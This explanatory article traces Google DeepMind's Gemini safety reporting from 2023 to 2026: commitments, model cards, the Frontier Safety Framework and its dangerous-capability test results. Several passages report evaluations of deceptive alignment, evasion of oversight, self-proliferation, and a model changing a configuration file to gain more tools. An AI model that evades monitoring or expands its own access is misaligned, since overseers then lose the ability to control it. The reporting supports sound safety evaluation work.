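# Google DeepMind's Gemini models and their safety reporting, 2023 to 2026

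## Gemini 1.0 and 1.5: the first reports and the first safety framework (2023–2024)

Gemini is a family of AI models from Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. The models are multimodal, meaning they work with images, audio and video as well as text. Google launched the first generation in December 2023 and had reached the fourth by the autumn of 2026. It also published documents on how it tested the models for safety. The earliest was a chapter in a longer technical report. By 2026, Google was publishing a long report in which it said it could not rule out that a model had reached two thresholds for severe risk.

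Google formed Google DeepMind on 20 April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with the Brain team of Google Research. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder who became head of the combined unit, told staff in a note that the work called for greater speed and simpler decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023). The Next Web reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the unit's first big project would be a series of multimodal models, the series that became Gemini.

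Each generation comes in several sizes. In the first, Ultra was the largest and most capable model, Pro was a cheaper one for general use, and Nano was small enough to run on a phone. Gemini 1.5 added Flash, a fast and inexpensive model below Pro.

A technical report is a long paper on how a company built a model family, how well the models perform and how the company tested them. A model card is much shorter and covers a model's uses, limits, test results and safety findings. Developers who build on a model need this information to judge what the model is suitable for, and outsiders need it to check the company's safety claims.

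### What Google had promised to publish

Google was under no general legal duty to release either kind of document, but it had made promises. On 21 July 2023 it was one of seven companies that accepted a set of voluntary commitments, which the administration announced in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The exact terms are in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Under the sixth commitment, the companies would publish a report for every significant new public release. Each report was to contain:

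- the safety evaluations conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to disclose them;
- limitations in performance that bear on how people should use the model;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

The commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Examples of that frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's own PaLM 2. The reporting commitment also had no deadline, so a company could release a model first and argue later about when the report was due.

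Ten months later, on 21 May 2024, Google signed a second set of promises at an international summit in Seoul. These were the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. They reaffirmed that they would publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They also promised "public transparency" on how they carried out their other commitments, including risk assessments and thresholds, and agreed to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing the risks. A company could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Like the earlier promises, the Seoul commitments set no deadline for reports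 on individual models, although they did set one for the framework. Critics later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

### Gemini 1.0 and the 90% score

Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) reported in *Introducing Gemini* that the Ultra version beat the best earlier results on 30 of 32 academic benchmarks. They highlighted its score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects including law, medicine and physics. The exam's creators had estimated human expert performance at 89.8%, so Google could present Ultra as the first model to outperform experts.

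Ultra's lead over GPT-4 depended on the testing method. Google's Gemini Team reported two sets of scores in the technical report, *Gemini* (2023). For the headline result, the model answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the answers agreed, that answer counted. Otherwise, the model used the single answer it rated most likely, without written reasoning. Ultra scored 90.04% this way and GPT-4 scored 87.29%. With the more usual five-shot method, in which the model sees five solved examples before it answers, GPT-4 led with 86.4% to Ultra's 83.7%.

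The elaborate method raised Ultra's score by more than six points and GPT-4's by less than one. Both comparisons are legitimate, and Google included both in its table, but in the text it compared Ultra's 90.04% with a previous record of 86.4%, which was GPT-4's five-shot score. The claim about human experts holds only under the elaborate method.

On launch day in December, Google put a tuned version of Pro into its chatbot, Bard, in English and in more than 170 countries and territories. Ultra, the model with that score, was to follow early in 2024. Pichai and Hassabis explained that Google was still completing safety checks on Ultra, including attacks by outside testers, and refining it with human feedback.

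The delay also affected when the White House commitments required a full safety report. Ultra was beyond the 2023 frontier by Google's own account, but Pro probably was not, since its five-shot MMLU score of 71.8% was below the 78.4% of the largest PaLM 2 model. On a strict reading, Google therefore did not have to publish a full report until it released Ultra.

### What the safety chapter contained

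The launch-day edition of *Gemini* had a chapter of about four pages, called "Responsible Deployment", that was mostly about process. Google described who assessed the models' impact, which kinds of content its policies covered (child safety, hate speech and harassment among them), and how it separated the tests developers used to improve the models from the review tests run by a different group. To reduce harmful answers, staff listed about 20 types of harm, wrote or generated prompts likely to provoke them, and trained the model on better replies. Google wrote that this had dealt with most of the harmful text cases it had identified in Pro, but did not say how many cases there were or what share remained.

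The only figures in the chapter were about factual accuracy. Training to improve it had cut Pro's rate of inaccurate answers on a set of factual questions from 7.9% to 3.4%. After this training, the model also admitted that a question was unanswerable in 69% of the test cases, up from none. Google mentioned "ongoing testing" for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biological hazards, persuasion and cybersecurity, but gave no results and promised more detail in a later report. Model cards were then mainly internal documents, which Google would also use to decide what to tell the public.

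After renaming Bard in February 2024, Google revised the *Gemini* report, adding a much fuller safety chapter and a model card for Ultra in the appendix. According to the revised report, early versions had given way to simple jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, on subjects including violence and self-harm. Testers still found weaknesses in Ultra across the content policies with mild attacks, and more with stronger ones. Medical advice and harassment were the weakest areas for text. The models also worked less well on photographs from poorer regions and from outside North America and Europe.

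Even so, readers could seldom tell how large a problem was. For example, Google reported "sequential improvement over time" in how often answers broke its content policies, but did not give the rate itself. It was more exact about its testing. In one exercise, 164 Google employees from 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations to Gemini Advanced, the paid chatbot that ran on Ultra.

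Groups outside Google also tested a December 2023 version of Ultra for several weeks, designing their own tests and writing their own reports. Google did not name the groups in the chapter or publish their findings. It also did not give them the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or the version that existed before safety training. Some groups could switch off part of the safety filtering, but Google wanted most of the testing done with the filters on, so that it would resemble ordinary use. That is a sensible way to test a product, but it is less useful for finding out what a model could do for someone who had stolen the weights or found a way past the filters.

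### The first dangerous-capability tests

The largest addition to the revised edition was a summary of tests for capabilities that could enable large-scale harm. The tests covered five areas, and Google intended them as an early warning of where it would need better safeguards.

The cybersecurity test used capture-the-flag challenges, a standard exercise in which a contestant must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers gave the model a command line so it could run programs and read their output. Ultra solved various entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning. They were also poor at spotting vulnerabilities in source code.

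To test persuasion and deception, people talked one-to-one with the models. The models deceived or influenced some participants, but the results were mixed. A third group of tests covered self-proliferation, the ability of an AI agent to gather resources and improve itself without help. The agents did not come close to succeeding on most of those tasks. The situational awareness tests gave the models an incentive to notice and modify the systems they were running on, but the models generally failed to notice the opportunity unless the testers gave them hints.

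The last area was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. Specialists judged the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions on each of three subjects (biological, radiological and nuclear), using criteria such as accuracy and whether a non-expert could act on the answer. For chemistry, Google used more than 360 closed-ended questions about chemical hazards, without human raters. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to provide CBRN information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

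Google described all of this in one table, with almost no scores. It also did not state what result would have worried it. Solving entry-level hacking challenges was evidently acceptable, but Google did not say how many harder ones Ultra would have had to solve before it held the model back.

Google promised a fuller paper, and Mary Phuong and colleagues published it in March 2024, the month after Ultra's release. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described two of its contributions: predictions about future capabilities from expert forecasters, and methods for estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. A pass-or-fail test gives a zero both to a model that fails at the first step and to one that fails at the last, though the second may need only a small improvement to succeed.

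### The image generator

In February 2024 Google renamed Bard as Gemini and began selling access to Ultra through Gemini Advanced. Within weeks, news outlets reported that the chatbot's new image generator had produced pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms, and of non-white American founding fathers, when users asked for historical scenes. On 22 February Google stopped the tool from generating images of people.

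Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave Google's explanation the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people so that, for example, a request for a picture of a football player would not always produce someone of the same ethnicity. It had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

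The published safety tests did not cover this kind of failure. In the report, the Gemini Team presented image generation as one of the models' strengths and showed examples, but the safety results in the revised edition of *Gemini* were all for text that a model wrote in response to text, images or video. The chatbot's image generator ran on a separate Google model, Imagen 2, so even a thorough test of Ultra could have missed the fault.

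The bias tests also mainly measured a different error. Google used three sets of questions about harmful stereotypes to check whether a model would reinforce them. One set scores answers from −1 (against the stereotype) to 1 (in line with it), and the average was close to zero. In principle, a scale like that can also show overcorrection. But it could not have revealed this fault, which was in how a product handled requests for pictures, because it measures written answers to fixed questions.

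### Gemini 1.5

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in the same month. Its main advance was a longer context window, the amount of material a model can take into account at once. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gemini 1.0 had a window of 32,768 tokens, while Gemini 1.5 Pro could handle up to a million, though at first only a limited group of testers could use the full length. Google estimated that a million tokens could hold more than 700,000 words or an hour of video, so a user could put a whole set of documents or a large codebase into a single request.

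### The Frontier Safety Framework, version 1.0

Google tested Gemini 1.0 for dangerous capabilities but did not publish any rules for acting on the results. It published its first such rules, the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. The FSF covers severe risks from the most capable models. Dragan and colleagues described these risks at the time as beyond the capabilities of existing models.

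The framework's central idea is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), a level of ability at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could help cause a harm, then asks what minimum abilities the model would need. For example, a lack of knowledge stops many non-experts from making biological weapons, so a model that supplied that knowledge could make an attack more likely. The framework began with seven CCLs in four areas (Google DeepMind, 2024).

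| Area | Critical Capability Level | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy level 1 | Acquire resources by itself and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Significantly help a non-expert to develop known biological threats |
| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement level 1 | Significantly help an expert to develop new biological threats that could cause a very serious incident |
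| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organizations |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement level 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as on critical infrastructure |
| Machine learning R&D | Level 1 | Greatly speed up AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
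| Machine learning R&D | Level 2 | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labor |

The list of CCLs did not match the Gemini 1.0 tests. It left out persuasion and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, though Google named the three weapon types as candidates for a later version. The first CCLs mostly covered what humans could do with a model, and Google left for later the risk that an AI system might itself act against people.

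Google planned "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model was approaching a CCL. It aimed to repeat them whenever effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of further fine-tuning. Their threshold therefore had to be low enough that a model scoring below it would not reach the CCL before the next round.

Once a model triggered the alarm, Google would draw up a response plan with two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the weights from theft, since a thief could remove any safety training. Their levels ran from 0, ordinary corporate practice, to 4, at which humans generally cannot access the weights. Deployment measures limit what users can get from the model, and their levels ran from 0 to 3. At level 2, Google would release a model only after testers working for Google had attacked the safeguards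 and shown that they met a target. That target would come from a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy. Level 3 required high confidence that nobody could access the dangerous capability, and Google acknowledged that no one yet knew how to achieve this.

If the safeguards were not ready in time, Google would pause deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise test. The second option is reasonable when the first test is crude and may have given a false positive, but it also meant that a positive result did not commit Google to pause.

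Google had also not yet decided which security and deployment levels each CCL would require. It said it would develop the early warning tests but gave no pass marks for them, and it aimed to have the whole framework in place by early 2025. In *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the full document was only six pages long and told readers to compare it with the equivalents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google has since revised the framework three times.

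When it published the framework, Google DeepMind promised only to release "substantive revisions" of it. The company was "exploring internal policies" on alerting relevant outside bodies when a model triggered a warning. It did not promise to publish test results or to tell the public that a model had reached a CCL. Any promise to report on how the framework worked in practice came from the Seoul commitments, which allowed exceptions for risk and commercial secrecy.

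## Gemini 2.0 and 2.5: the dispute over late model cards (December 2024 to October 2025)

With the second generation of Gemini, Google's safety documents began to appear well after the models. Google started releasing Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 and built it for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and use other software along the way. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report for both 2.0 and 2.5, the 2.0 models were the first Gemini models trained to use tools such as Google Search. Google also released an experimental version in December 2024, Flash Thinking, which it had trained to spend extra computing time reasoning before answering.

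The main model, 2.0 Flash, went on general release on 5 February 2025, according to *Gemini 2.0 Flash* (2025), a review by the security company Promptfoo. Google published the model card 69 days later, on 15 April. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that Flash broke the company's content policies slightly less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro in text, and slightly more often when a question included an image. Google called the overall rates low but did not give them. The main fault it admitted was that the model sometimes refused harmless questions, such as "Do I sound Italian?" Google listed Frontier Safety Framework tests among its checks but gave no results, and promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences".

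The larger 2.0 Pro never got past the experimental stage, and Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, has no card for it. Google later included some of 2.0 Pro's test scores in its successor's card.

### The Frontier Safety Framework, version 2.0

Google published the second version of the FSF on 4 February 2025, the day before Flash's general release. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), says the company had already used the framework in evaluating Gemini 2.0.

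The new version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), unlike the first, recommended a security level for each CCL, using a scale from RAND, an American research organization. It recommended level 2 for models that could help with CBRN or cyber attacks, level 3 for a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Google addressed these recommendations to the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar rules.

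Google also changed the list of dangers. It replaced the two thresholds for biological weapons with one CBRN threshold, which a model would reach if it could significantly help someone with few resources to use scientific methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, and so substantially increase that person's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Google dropped the autonomy CCL and added two for "deceptive alignment", its term for the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. A model would reach the first if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google could not rule out its undermining human control without further safeguards. Google planned to have an automated monitor read the written reasoning of such a model. At the second, monitoring would no longer be enough, and Google had no solution yet.

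Google would now write a safety case for every misuse CCL, and a corporate review body would have to approve it before the model became generally available. Google defined general availability as a public release meant for production use and without significant restrictions. The rule therefore did not apply to experimental and preview releases, even those open to the public.

Google now used the term "alert threshold" for the test result that triggers its early warning. It still did not promise to publish results. If a model reached a CCL and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, the company said it would "aim to" share information with governments.

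### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It was a "thinking" model like Flash Thinking, could take in about three hours of video, and was far better at programming than its predecessors. On SWE-bench Verified, a test that asks models to fix real software faults, Google reported a score of 67.2%, up from 34.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google said at launch that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". That claim brought the model within the White House commitments, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier.

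| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model | 0 |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that the model card is missing | 15 |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Google expands the card to 17 pages and adds details of its dangerous-capability tests | 34 |
| 9 May | Google updates the card to cover a new version of the model | 45 |
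| Second half of June | Google publishes the technical report | At least 83 |

The first criticism came within days, when the newsletter Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and pointed out that Google's announcement did not mention safety. The newsletter argued that without a model card, outsiders could not know whether Google had done any safety testing.

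On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" had preceded the release, and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no card, and that Google had not answered their question about whether it had given the model to the British or American government's AI safety institute.

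Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave a different defense on 3 April. Doshi said this was a limited, experimental release to collect feedback, and that Google would publish a card when it launched the production version. But Google had opened the model to all of its free users only days earlier, as TIME noted, and there were hundreds of millions of them.

The card of 16 April drew further criticism. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called it "meager" and saw a "race to the bottom" among AI companies. He suggested that the test results were missing because Google might not have finished its safety testing, or might have decided to hold the results until everyone could use the model. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project also found the card too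 sparse. Gülen (2025) reported their complaint that Google had not mentioned the FSF, although the card did list FSF tests among Google's checks, without giving the results.

In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) report that a Google spokesperson called any suggestion of broken commitments "inaccurate". The company would publish a fuller report "once per model family", after general availability. Bankston saw a danger in that policy too, because companies often adapt a model for a particular job, such as coding, and the adapted version can behave quite differently from the original. One report per family might leave such versions without published results.

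It is still unclear whether Google had finished testing for dangerous capabilities by 25 March. Its spokesperson named two kinds of test on 2 April, but not the FSF tests. Google later wrote in the expanded card that its results for Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. Google could have released 2.5 Pro on that basis before finishing the FSF tests, but the card does not give their dates.

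Other companies were also late. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and took the same 22 days to publish a safety report. xAI released Grok 4 in July and still had not published a report for it at the end of August.

### What Google added to the card

The first edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had benchmark scores, a short account of the safety process and five figures comparing the model's behavior with Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Google wrote that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

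By 9 May, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had about ten pages of FSF results. Google had also recalculated the five comparisons with improved tests, and some changed considerably. In the April edition, the March model's rate of content policy violations on questions with images was 4.2 percentage points lower than 1.5 Pro's. In the May edition, the gap for the same model was 0.8 points. The improvement in text grew from 3.6 points to 7.0. Google again published only the differences, not the rates.

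The most important new finding concerned cybersecurity. A model reaches the Cyber Uplift Level 1 CCL if it can cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack to a tenth or less of the level required with 2024 AI tools. Google first gave 2.5 Pro the kind of capture-the-flag challenges it had used on earlier models. The March version solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. A poor result on these tests can show that a model is unable to run a whole attack alone, but not that it would be little help to a human attacker, who might use it for steps the challenges do not cover.

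Google therefore added a second set of challenges, on four skills that attackers need: finding information about a target, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. The model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, which Google set at the level of an experienced professional. Google concluded that 2.5 Pro had not reached the CCL but had passed the alert threshold, and that a revised model might reach the CCL within months. It began testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. The new version released in May got about the same results on the second set. Google did not publish the score that marks the alert threshold, so outsiders could not judge how far the model had passed it.

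The model reached no alert threshold in the other three areas:

- **CBRN:** Experts found the answers more detailed and accurate than those of earlier models, but the model did not consistently help with the hardest steps in making a weapon. Google's own experts did not assess open-ended answers about chemical weapons. It left that to outside testers, whose results it did not include.
- **Machine learning research:** On average, the model achieved 10–30% of expert performance on tasks that take a person several hours. Its best attempts sometimes matched or beat a good human solution.
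- **Deceptive alignment:** The model solved 2 of 5 challenges in acting without arousing suspicion and 2 of 11 in understanding its own situation. In one of the latter, it had to give itself access to more tools by changing a configuration file, and it succeeded in 46% of trials.

These results gave outsiders much more to examine than the Gemini 1.0 report had. But the public had been using the model for a month before Google published details of the tests.

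### The lawmakers' letter

The dispute resumed on 29 August 2025, when PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI, published an open letter from 60 British lawmakers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories, accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust" over the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling those commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The accusation concerns several promises, and it is stronger for some than for others.

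The companies had promised to assess risks before deployment, taking outside evaluations into account "as appropriate". Google says it did its own testing before release. In its reply to the letter, it also said that the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, checks its models and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But Google told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the public release, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release it. This is a serious weakness, but it is hard to call it a breach because "as appropriate" gives the company so much discretion.

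The promise to report publicly on capabilities, limitations and risk assessments had no deadline. Google published a card after 22 days and detailed test results after 34, which was late by any sensible standard but eventually met the promise's terms. The signatories wrote that only a "minimal" card had appeared after a month. That was true of the first edition but not of the 17-page card that replaced it on 28 April.

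The lawmakers had a stronger case on Google's promise to explain how outsiders, including governments, were involved. In April, Google did not answer direct questions about the British and American institutes. The expanded card mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Google did not name any until August, five months after the release, when it told TIME that they included the UK institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. On an ordinary reading, Google had not kept its promise during those months. Its best defense is again that the commitments set no date.

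The signatories also rejected the label "experimental" as an excuse, arguing that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it. They asked Google to adopt that definition, to publish a timeline for its future safety reports, and to say which outside bodies test each model and when. Adopting the definition would have closed a gap also found in FSF 2.0, which required a safety case only before general availability.

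### Deep Think and the CBRN threshold

Google had already released one model and its card on the same day. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning at once, launched on 1 August 2025 with a 20-page card.

In July, an advanced version of Deep Think had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That version needed hours to solve the problems, and Google gave it only to a selected group of mathematicians and researchers, according to The Decoder. The version released to the public was much faster and scored 60.7% on the 2025 olympiad problems, enough for a bronze medal.

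Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) states that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN CCL. This was the first time Google had published such a finding about a Gemini model. Multiple-choice tests and expert review of written answers both showed improvement, so Google had eight internal and seven external experts work through specific attack scenarios. They estimated how much the model would increase a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They judged that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

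Other evidence was less alarming. Outside testers found that the model sometimes made mistakes only an expert would notice, which would be a serious problem for an amateur relying on it. Google also noted that an attacker would still need specialized skills and restricted materials. The company concluded that Deep Think had passed the alert threshold, but that more study was needed to determine whether it had reached the CCL.

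Google released the model anyway, with safeguards designed for the CCL, including measures to block dangerous answers and limits on each person's use. Automated monitoring flagged suspicious use for human reviewers, who could have accounts shut down. Google reasoned that making a weapon would take many conversations over a long period, which would give it more chances to notice. It also wrote a safety case, which its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before the launch. FSF 2.0 did not require this, since Google had not established that the model had reached the CCL. But the company did not publish the safety case or say how well the safeguards had worked against its testers, so outsiders could not check whether they were adequate.

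In other areas, Deep Think improved without reaching a new threshold. It solved all 13 medium capture-the-flag challenges and 3 of the 13 hard ones, and remained past the cyber alert threshold. On the machine learning tasks, where a score of 1 represents a good human-written solution, its combined score over many attempts was 0.96, compared with 0.73 for the March version of 2.5 Pro.

Google reversed its CBRN finding in November, writing in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". It did not describe the analysis. Google had redefined the CCL in September and did not say which definition it had applied to Deep Think. The reversal may well be right, since the original finding was explicitly provisional, but outsiders had less evidence for it than for the original finding.

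### Models for images, browsers and robots

In 2025 Google also built specialized models on Gemini that can cause harm in ways a text chatbot cannot. Flash Image edits photographs, so a user could place a real person in a false scene. Computer Use operates a web browser, where it might make an unwanted purchase or follow instructions that a scammer has hidden in a page. The Robotics models control machines that could injure someone. Google DeepMind lists model cards for all three, dated between 25 September and 7 October 2025. The CCLs do little to address these everyday harms because Google designed them for rarer and much more severe ones.

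## Gemini 3 to 3.8: a separate report on dangerous capabilities (November 2025 to September 2026)

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, together with a model card and a separate 25-page report on its Frontier Safety Framework tests. After Gemini 2.5 Pro's release, the public had waited 34 days for that kind of detail.

Gemini 3 Pro could take in up to a million tokens of text, images, audio, video or code, and Deep Think was now an optional mode instead of a separate model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the online card for its successor, reports that Gemini 3 Pro fixed 76.2% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt at each. Without tools, it scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

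Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes the usual comparisons for everyday harms. Compared with 2.5 Pro, the rate of content policy violations was 10.4 percentage points lower for text but 3.1 points higher for questions with images. Staff who reviewed the flagged answers found that nearly all the apparent setbacks were false alarms or not serious. Google still did not publish the rates themselves.

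### What FSF 3.0 had changed

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro under version 3.0 of the framework, which it had published on 22 September. That version defines the CBRN and cyber CCLs by the harm a model would probably add in the real world. A model reaches the CBRN threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift, in a set of attack scenarios, to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The cyber threshold uses the same measure of harm instead of the old test of whether a model cut the resources needed for an attack to a tenth.

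Expected harm depends on both how likely an attack is to succeed and how bad it would be. A model could therefore give accurate answers about weapons and remain below the CCL if Google judged that the answers would help few attackers succeed. Expected harm is closer to what the public cares about than the number of challenges a model solves, but it is harder for outsiders to check because it depends on Google's assumptions about attackers. Google called its own estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data.

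The new version also added a CCL for harmful manipulation, which a model would reach if someone could use it to substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, resulting in severe harm. Another addition was that models reaching a CCL for AI research would need a safety case before large-scale use inside Google. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that such models can pose risks even if Google never releases them to the public.

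Google also began requiring a safety case before any external deployment of a model that had reached a misuse CCL, including experimental and preview releases, for which FSF 2.0 had not required one.

### CBRN: better scores, but no alert

Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any CCL. For CBRN, it based this on several kinds of test.

Multiple-choice questions tested knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, especially on the questions about cloning DNA. Its score on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments did not change significantly. Google also asked open-ended questions covering attackers with different resources and aims. The answers were mostly accurate but added little to what was already online, and they lacked the detail that an attacker with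 modest resources would need.

In the expert red-teaming, specialists split each attack scenario into stages and summarized what a person could learn about each stage from the internet alone. They then tried to get more useful information from the model. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the model mainly saved time in gathering public information. Its answers on nuclear weapons were generally accurate and usable, but again contained little new information.

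None of these tests shows whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work. Google therefore also considered preliminary results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded. Novices did laboratory tasks related to a biological threat, some with AI models and others with only the internet. This is the most direct evidence of the four, but the trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Gemini 3 Pro. Google gave no figures from the trial and said only that the evidence as a whole, including the trial, did not show the kind of uplift that would meet the CCL.

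Outside testers reached similar conclusions. They found that the model could save time for people with technical training but was of little use to others and sometimes hindered them. On radiological and nuclear risks, they rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

Google did not name these testers, although when TIME asked, it had named four of the groups that tested Gemini 2.5. Without names, readers cannot judge the testers' expertise or ask them whether Google summarized their work fairly. Google responds that the groups chose their own methods and that their findings agreed with Google's.

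The outside testers also worked on an earlier version of the model, and so did Google's staff for the full CBRN and misalignment tests. Google wrote that the final version was not materially more capable, and it ran some further CBRN tests to check. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating months of work after every small change, but the public has to trust Google's judgment of which changes are small.

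The redefined CBRN alert threshold is a bigger difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had passed the old threshold in August, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new one, even though it scored higher on some of the biology questions. Google did not say whether Gemini 3 Pro would have passed the old threshold, so readers cannot tell how much of the change came from the model and how much from the definition. Google defended the new definition as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm" and kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

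### Cybersecurity: above the alert threshold, below the CCL

Google's process for getting from test scores to a decision is clearest in its cyber results. Google started with more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and attacks on infrastructure. Specialists divided each attack into seven phases, from researching the target to achieving the final aim, and estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might automate. Google used these estimates to interpret its test results.

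The first tests were the challenges in separate skills that Google had already used on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google concentrated on the 12 hard ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. (Google had reported 4 for the early versions of 2.5 Pro.) Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google counted both because specialists judged that it could probably have solved them without one.

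Part of the improvement may come from the test conditions. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro more steps per attempt and extra tools, including web search, and warned against exact comparisons with older models. It prioritized finding out what the newest model could do, which is right for a safety test.

Google had expected these challenges to become too easy for models, so it worked with an outside company on 13 harder ones that simulate whole attacks. Typically, the model has to survey a target, exploit a weakness to get in, map the internal network and then break into a second machine. Gemini 3 Pro did not complete any of the 13.

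The model's high score on separate skills put it above the alert threshold, since a model with those skills could make parts of an attack cheaper. Crossing that threshold was only an early warning. The model failed all 13 full attacks, which Google took as confirmation that it was still below the CCL.

That last step is open to question, because these tests again measure what a model can do alone, not how much it would help a skilled criminal. The score of 0 out of 13 also does not show how far the model got in each attack. Google's specialists reviewed the detailed results before deciding and may have had good answers to both points, but Google did not publish their reasoning.

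The outside testers found the model faster than people at some well-defined tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out how a program works from its compiled code). It still struggled with hard tasks. Google released it with safeguards against cyber misuse and had teams attack those safeguards, but gave no figures for how often the attacks succeeded.

### Manipulation: a chatbot against flashcards

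To test manipulation, Google recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for research volunteers. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and allowed to use manipulative techniques. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google recorded how strongly people held their views before and after, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

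The chatbot changed people's beliefs and behavior more than the flashcards did on most measures. But Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than 2.5 Pro, and neither came near the alert threshold. Google later reported that the model's highest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6, meaning the odds of a change were 3.6 times as high with the chatbot as with the flashcards.

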